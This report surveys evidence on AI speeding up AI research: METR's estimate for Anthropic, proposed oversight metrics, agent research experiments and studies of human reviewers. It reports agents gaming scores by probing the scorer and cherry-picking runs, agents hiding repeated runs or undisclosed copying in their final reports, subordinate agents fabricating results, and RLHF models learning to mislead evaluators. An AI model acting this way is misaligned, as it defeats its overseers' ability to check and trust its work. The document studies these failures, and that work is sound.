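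Choosing what to try next is harder to grade. Anthropic collected 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the 64% result does not mean the model has better judgement than researchers in general. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

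### METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to find out how much this activity was speeding up progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

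The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, while a team spends six months studying a model, the score rises about as much as it used to in eleven months, or between nine and seventeen months across the confidence interval.

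METR also got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

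In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. dprkay agrees with METR that the data rule out a jump alone. With only a jump, overseers would have faced one unusually different model and could then have caught up. A steeper slope also leaves them less time to study every later model.

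According to Anthropic's June figures, the length of task that models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. But this measure is nearing its limit, since METR could only say that Mythos Preview handled tasks of "at least" sixteen hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

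METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and by itself has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

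Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information and let METR disclose the removals. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

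Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had forecast a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that document, with a central estimate just below two and a remark that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

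METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets the later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2. Applying the threshold therefore requires judgement, at present mainly Anthropic's.

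### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's code output has grown much faster than its models have improved, and its employees' estimates of their own speed-up vary widely. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelve times.

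| What the number measures | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8× | 2024 |
| Output as staff estimated it, March 2026 | 4× | Work without AI |
| Speed-up in informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12× | Work without internal models |
| Rate of improvement on the capabilities index since October 2025 | 1.9× | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The amount of code engineers write is a measure of activity, and they can write a lot without getting much done. Staff estimates are meant to measure productivity, the useful work a person gets done in a given time, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Models are far better now, so the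 slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason for caution with surveys.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its model at the time, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and had based this partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

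METR also criticised the argument around the survey for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

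Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from the code figures that AI plausibly more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers get done, though others at METR disagree. He supposes that engineers used to spend half their time on code, and that each piece of work requires a fixed amount of code and of other work. If writing code then took no time, they could finish at most twice as much work and would need at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so either the rest of their work also sped up or the extra code replaced some of it.

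A reader of Kwa's post gave a reason for doubt. The reader's team can test more product ideas now that code takes less effort to write, but it finds good ones about as often as before. A research group in the same position could run many more experiments and learn only a little more from them.

Cotra reasons in the other direction, from faster progress to the amount of extra research labour needed to produce it:

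1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to do more than its share. Say each used to supply half of the progress. To double the total, software must improve three times as fast, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Cotra puts the increase at two to three times.
2. Better software takes labour and experiments. Under the square-root formula from the last section, with no extra compute for experiments, research that is two to three times as productive needs four to nine times as much labour.
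3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher speed, researchers would need still more help to keep it up, perhaps ten times the labour.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to the twelve times that staff report. A researcher could therefore be right about working ten times as fast even if the company's models improve only twice as fast. Cotra compares working at that speed to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A regulator or other outside overseer without the same tools would have one day to oversee what amounts to ten days of work.

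The estimate depends on how much labour can make up for scarce chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of progress rules out the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks, because Anthropic got that far without hitting one. Bottlenecks could still appear later, and some improvements may only show up in larger training runs. Davidson also attributes part of the recent progress to advances that became easier to make, for example in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so extra labour would not be needed to explain that part.

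### The oversight gap

A company would have to measure oversight as well as output to find out whether people are keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics to measure both. It defines oversight broadly, as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

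Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight. A company with skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools has high capacity, but its oversight gap is still large if it skips the reviews because a release is late.

Automation can increase the need for checking while reducing a company's capacity to do it. It adds to the work that needs checking, and it can also make mistakes matter more. If models improve twice as fast, a decision to train the next one may bring a larger jump in capability, so a bad decision could do more harm. A company that needs fewer researchers will also have fewer people to do the checking, and those people will have less firsthand knowledge of the work.

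But automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not tolerate. AI reviewers may find faults that people miss, as Anthropic's did. Researchers who no longer write code have more time for oversight, provided they don't use it to make models more capable.

Several of the proposed metrics resemble figures the companies already publish, such as tests of research ability and staff surveys. OpenAI's November report also compares spending on agents with the cost of human labour, which is close to a metric for how far AI has replaced people in the research budget. The published figures give less information about the five metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend for tracking oversight.

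| Oversight metric | Closest public figure from OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | A section of OpenAI's November report |
| How well past oversight worked | Anthropic's estimate that an AI reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI's statement that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy models, without a figure |
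| Attempts by AI systems to subvert controls | Accounts of particular incidents, not a rate |
| What agents have permission to do | OpenAI's description of tighter restrictions after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July |

Data on how researchers spend their time can help measure oversight only if they separate checking agents' work from directing it. An OpenAI researcher who spent one hour a day checking in August would have had to cover about 25 hours of agent work in that hour. A rise in the ratio of agent work to checking time could be good news if better monitors had taken over the routine checks, but it could also mean that people had stopped checking.

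To tell these apart, a company would also need to know how many defects escape review. It can only count the defects it eventually finds, so a company that stopped looking would appear to be doing better. One remedy is to thoroughly re-examine a random sample of changes that passed review. Of the five metrics, Chan and colleagues expect retrospective checks on oversight to take the most effort. They think time use, permissions and high-stakes decisions are the easiest places to start.

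The published figures on code, agent hours and success rates measure understanding only indirectly, and so would a complete set. In a more direct test, researchers would write down predictions of how a new model will behave in situations it has not yet encountered, then compare them with what the model does. If the predictions got worse from one generation of models to the next, people would be falling behind, even if they had missed few defects.

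Commercial secrecy explains some of the missing measurements, but probably not most of them. Knowing how many hours people spend checking agents, or what share of defects they miss, would hardly help a competitor build a better model. Publishing these figures could embarrass the company, and details of the missed defects might help an attacker. For more sensitive matters, such as AI's part in high-stakes decisions and attempts to subvert controls, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

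## Experiments in which agents carry out AI research

Figures from inside AI companies show how much work agents do, but outsiders can't follow that work from beginning to end. Experiments make this possible, because researchers give agents a whole problem, record every step and compare the result with what people achieved. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, with very different results. In one, agents did far better than two human researchers, and in another, experts rejected the agents' papers.

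The agents that did so well worked on an outcome-gradable problem, which is a research problem on which a computer can score success automatically.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of agents that Anthropic set to work on a small version of the problem of how people can supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team was created to work on the same problem. Researchers study it today using two models. A small, weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. A larger, stronger model then learns from those labels. If the strong model only copied the weak one, it would end up no better. The goal is to train it to draw on its own abilities and do as well as if all the labels had been correct.

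In the main task, the models had to pick which of two chatbot answers to the same request people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts), and the student had 4 billion. Both are tiny by present standards, which kept each training run under two hours.

The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

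Suppose the teacher picks the right answer 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels would pick it 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 70% using only the teacher's labels closes half the gap and scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as a student trained on correct labels.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. With the accuracies in the example, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

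The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The two researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Even so, the agents' score of 0.97 means they closed almost all of the gap, and $18,000 is a small sum for a research project.

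Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, but it could read the others' findings on a shared forum and copy their code. People's one important contribution was to give each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and made slower progress. In preliminary tests, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents without one, because they rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of the idea. The agents did best when people pointed them in roughly the right direction and then left them alone, but this also meant that people saw little of the work.

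### Ideas that people could still follow

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but described a few as alien. One, which scored 0.75, was to judge which of the teacher's labels were reliable by checking them against the student's view of the data.

The student model represents each example as a list of numbers, and examples that it treats as similar have similar lists. The method scores a label higher if the example's nearest neighbours have the same label, if a simple statistical model can predict the label from the numbers, and if the example has many close neighbours. It also favours examples on which the teacher's confidence was about 89%, on the reasoning that a label given with very high confidence may come from a shortcut and one given with very low confidence is probably a guess. The method then trains the student on only the higher-scoring half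 of the examples.

A specialist can follow each step of this method and see the reason for it, even if few people would have thought of the combination. The agents' methods became more complicated at first, but later the scores kept rising while the code's length and complexity stayed about the same, so the gains did not come simply from adding more tricks.

According to Wen and colleagues, all the agents' ideas remained understandable, and understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. OpenAI based its 2022 plan for alignment research on this belief, and Jan Leike was an author of both that plan and this experiment. The evidence is encouraging, but it rests on the researchers' own impression of the time involved, and they were specialists in this problem.

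Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for outcomes, ideas that are hard to verify will eventually emerge. Science would then be "merely hill-climbing", raising a score step by step without anyone understanding why it rises. Under the heading "alien science", they welcome ideas that people would not have considered, but add that someone must still verify them. One remedy they suggest, but have not tried here, is to train agents for legibility so that people can follow their work. This training would need its own checks, since an agent could learn to give a clear and convincing explanation that is not the real reason its method works.

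### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Before the experiment, none of the authors had predicted any of these:

- On a second task, which was to judge answers to mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. On a third, which was to judge computer programs, they worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.
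- Agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values, kept the copy with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. An agent would submit its predictions, change one of them and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
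- On the programming task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked.

The experiment represents a future in which supervisors cannot check whether a program works by running it. A method that relies on this check is therefore no use for the original problem, even though running a program is ordinarily a sensible way to test it. An agent that sees only the score has no reason to avoid such a method.

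Picking the best of several runs can inflate a score. If chance gives results a standard deviation of about one percentage point, the best of 20 identical runs will on average be nearly two points above the true figure. The usual defence is to average many runs. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, in which the scorers ran every solution 200 times. With the same amount of chance variation, the average of 200 runs would typically be off by only 0.07 points.

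Repetition does not help against the other three tricks. When researchers tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and kept using tricks.

Wen and colleagues had also set aside test data that was harder or came from different sources, a standard way to catch methods that exploit quirks of one dataset. This failed on the mathematics and programming tasks because the test data had the same quirks. They had therefore used the chat task, the hardest to game, for the main experiment. Someone has to look at how a method works, or try it on something entirely new, to tell whether it draws out what the student knows or exploits an accident of the data.

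### What happened on new data and larger models

Two of the methods from the chat task were also tried on the mathematics and programming tasks. Only their settings could be adjusted. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied heavily on the student's guesses before any training, which were much worse for programs.

They then used a method that had scored 0.78 to train a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's production systems. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and combines this with the student's own prior prediction to produce corrected labels. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which is within chance variation. The researchers traced the problem to the larger model's prior predictions, which were too weak on this data to correct many labels. They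 suspect they elicited those predictions poorly, because they only asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token.

In both cases, people could diagnose the failure because they understood what the method depended on. They could not have known from its score of 0.78 alone whether to abandon the method, repair it or look for a fault in their own set-up.

Agents succeeded with two small models, but it is unclear what they would discover on large ones. Wen and colleagues found that research directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models, but these and other methods might work on more capable ones. It is also uncertain how closely a small model's mistakes resemble those of people supervising a system smarter than they are.

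### Scored problems that call for a new idea

Other experiments with automatic scores had more mixed results. The AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models make a total of 153 attempts to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Some attempts lasted eight days. The company found the quick feedback useful for testing research ability, but doubts that the resulting methods would be used in real model training.

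In the image-classifier contest, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on the existing record mostly by adjusting the method behind it, for example by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable, a newer Anthropic model, introduced new ideas, though it also gamed the rules, as the post's title indicates. New ideas need more explanation than a shorter training schedule, so people have more to understand behind each improvement as agents move from adjusting methods to inventing them.

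In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

Neither agent came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that technique's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

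Both agents nevertheless reported progress. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the records of their work show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). It mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its final report, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both agents described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had very little effect.

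Newer models, which had probably been trained on the human paper, still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest model score by partly rebuilding the paper's technique, but did not disclose this. Owen and Bye could tell it was drawing on the paper because it had searched the code it was given for the technique's abbreviation.

An automatic score therefore doesn't guarantee success. The gap between 0.97 and 15% may be partly due to different standards of comparison. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents had to beat a week of tuning, and in Epoch AI's they had to match an invention good enough to publish. For an overseer, the false reports may matter more than the low scores. Anyone who read only the agents' summaries would have believed that both had succeeded. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully.

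### Research questions that only experts can grade

Many research questions have no score for measuring progress. Someone has to decide which ideas to pursue, what evidence would settle the question and when to start again. Researchers have sometimes tested agents on such work by submitting the agents' papers to conferences, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

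Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two papers that people had written for NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing them for the conference. These researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge in detail whether the agent had made any progress.

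The first question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, but not in response to harmless changes. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web.

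The agents did the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the program that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

But the research itself went badly. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' starting points, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the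 inner workings of such models offer no advantage for detecting the problem. One of the judges, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human judges later raised, but listed the most serious ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the project.

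Unlike Epoch AI's agents, these agents did not inflate their results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five.

The papers were honestly reported but hard to understand. The organisers had asked both agents to rewrite them more clearly, yet Nguyen still could not separate the important points from the noise. The other judge, David Africa, described a text so dense and heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Few people were better prepared to read these papers than the two judges, so a manager reading a report from outside their own specialty would probably have more trouble.

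The investigation of the agents' failures also bears on oversight. Nine people, with some AI help, worked on the records of five runs, including two pilots and a later check. They could establish what the agents had done, down to the hour at which each one gave up an idea. But even after a complete and careful reading of the records, the paper's contributors still disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion. These explanations would lead to different predictions about where the agents will fail next.

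Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and some of the conditions worked against the agents. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had only six days, far less than the original authors. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and the team acknowledges that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the results. To check whether the model or the program around it was at fault, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding agent. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it found a better dataset. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model of the time, because the company had deliberately limited that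 model's abilities in AI research.

### Everyday research work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested more recent models on less ambitious work, using tasks that its own staff do. The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which a researcher tried in February to hand over three tasks to agents, which failed all of them. One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The new version looked good and worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Someone who didn't know the original could easily have accepted the new version.

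*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that by October the test had grown to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff grade the output by hand against a list of what they would expect from a human colleague, and an agent has to meet every expectation before Epoch AI would hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the expectations on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because a person would have to find and fix every mistake before using the work.

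In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial of several AI models and allowed them too few tokens to finish their work, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A colleague who read the conclusion without checking the set-up would have been misled about the models' abilities.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new set of six models. None of them met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models met the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to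 better work by people.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index but differ by 17 points on this work. The faster rise that METR found in Anthropic's index scores is therefore only a rough guide to how much the company's models have improved at research.

Epoch AI studies AI and writes about it but doesn't train leading models, so its tasks are a better guide to how agents handle analysis and communication than to how they write training code, where a company can test much of the work automatically. The test also uses the standard of Epoch AI's own staff, and another employer might accept work that they would send back. Epoch AI has already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and now partly automates that work.

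### When a score takes the place of understanding

The experiments used different models, and the oldest one had the greatest success.

| Experiment | Models | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automatic score | 0.97, against 0.23 for two people |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Authors of the original papers | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Owen and Bye | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic score, then people who read the records | At most 15% of a human paper's gains |
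| Hong | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others | Epoch AI's staff | No task at employee standard |

The kind of problem probably explains why the agents in Anthropic's experiment did so well, since a stronger model can't. They had a clear target, quick experiments and an immediate score for every attempt, so they could try many bad ideas and still succeed. Wen and colleagues question whether agents on such problems need good research judgement at all, or only enough variety in what they try. Agents without a score had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing, and did so badly.

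A laboratory can also use a score to adopt a result without understanding it. Wen and colleagues studied their agents' methods and so learned which ones cheated and why others failed on new data, but a company in a hurry might skip this step.

Without a score, people have to understand the work to judge it, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a thorough review takes an expert days. Suppose a laboratory ran 1,000 projects like theirs at once, each lasting six days. It would receive about 167 papers a day, and if each review took two days, it would need 333 full-time reviewers. A company is unlikely to employ that many experts, so it would have a strong incentive to turn open-ended questions into scored ones. Wen and colleagues recommend something similar for alignment research. They think the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve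 on without gaming them.

AI reviewers could also supply the score. In the shadow evaluations, they correctly rejected the agents' drafts, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents using a reviewer that reliably recognised good research. But both drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An agent trained to score well with such a reviewer would also have an incentive to look for its weaknesses, as Anthropic's agents did with a much simpler scoring system.

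## Experiments on people who review AI work

The experts who graded agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same research questions. Most people who check agents' work will know less about it and have less time. Psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise aircraft and other automated systems. Experiments on people who check what language models write are more recent. They are mostly small and test students and programmers on short tasks.

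### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the older research and described two related problems, complacency and bias. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than one should, and it appears when people have several jobs at once. In a typical experiment, participants do some tasks by hand while a machine handles another, and are supposed to step in if the machine fails. They miss failures because the manual tasks take up their attention.

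Automation bias affects people who get advice from a machine. They may overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out (an error of omission) or follow bad advice (an error of commission).

Both experts and beginners fell into these two habits. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A company therefore can't assume that senior staff or a second reviewer will solve the problem. The machines in this research were much simpler than today's agents, but Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation is about human attention, which has not changed since 2010.

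People may also have a good reason to check less. If one in 100 of an agent's results is wrong and each check takes half an hour, a reviewer needs an average of 50 hours to find one fault. If the agent improves until one result in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer needs 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Few people with other work to do would keep that up, even if the rare fault could be serious. Lermen thinks complacency is a greater problem in AI research because the work is hard to spot-check.

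Complacency appears when people have other tasks competing for their attention, so the thousand full-time readers in Lermen's calculation should be less prone to it than real supervisors. An OpenAI researcher in August had about 25 hours of agent work to keep track of each day, on top of their own work.

When operators stop controlling a system and only watch it, they lose understanding as well as attention. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, they get worse at predicting the system's decisions and the consequences, and they may have trouble finding the cause when it fails. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

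*Understanding Is Key*, an older study that observed railway signallers during their normal shifts, only partly replicated the laboratory findings. Signallers who often overrode their automated system differed from those who seldom did mainly in how well they understood it, rather than in how reliable or competent they thought it was. Those who understood the automation better and had more faith in it were more content to let it run unwatched. That may be sensible if their understanding is right, but an overseer who wrongly believes they understand an agent would also check it less often.

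### Judging answers under a time limit

Developers train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to write answers that the second one rates highly. If the raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the training doesn't discourage that mistake and may even reward it.

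Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead people even when nobody intends it. They had people judge answers from two small, 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF.

In one task, 35 evaluators hired online read a question about a long passage, the model's choice between two answers, and its argument for that choice. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

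The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but human evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators' error rates also rose.

| Task | Ratings that the training imitated | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions about a passage | Preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% | 48.2% |
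| Programs | Simple tests like those the evaluators wrote | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since random guessing between two possible answers would be wrong 50% of the time. After that training, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41% before.

The models had learned to quote evidence selectively or make it up, and to build arguments that were consistent but false. On the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder cases. Its programs also became less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

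The time limit probably explains much of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, an evaluator could read at most a fifth of a passage in three minutes. The correct answers in the dataset came from people who had no time limit, so people could answer the questions when they had enough time. The experiment is best seen as a test of people who cannot read most of the material and have to rely on the model's account of it. Anyone supervising a large number of agents will be in a similar position.

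These models are now very old, and ten students are a small group. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested stronger models by asking them to steer participants towards particular answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both misled participants more effectively than people with a financial incentive to do so. When the task was to steer participants towards correct answers, the advantage over people depended on the model. The models were following instructions to mislead, so the results are evidence of ability, not of a tendency to mislead unprompted.

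### What programmers know about code that AI wrote for them

A programmer who works with an AI system throughout might be expected to know more about how the result came about than an evaluator seeing it for the first time. Three experiments published in 2026 tested how much of this knowledge programmers keep when AI writes some of the code.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had a chatbot that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The chatbot group finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing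 errors. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails.

Keeping participants from using AI was difficult. In a pilot with 39 participants, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another with 107, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings.

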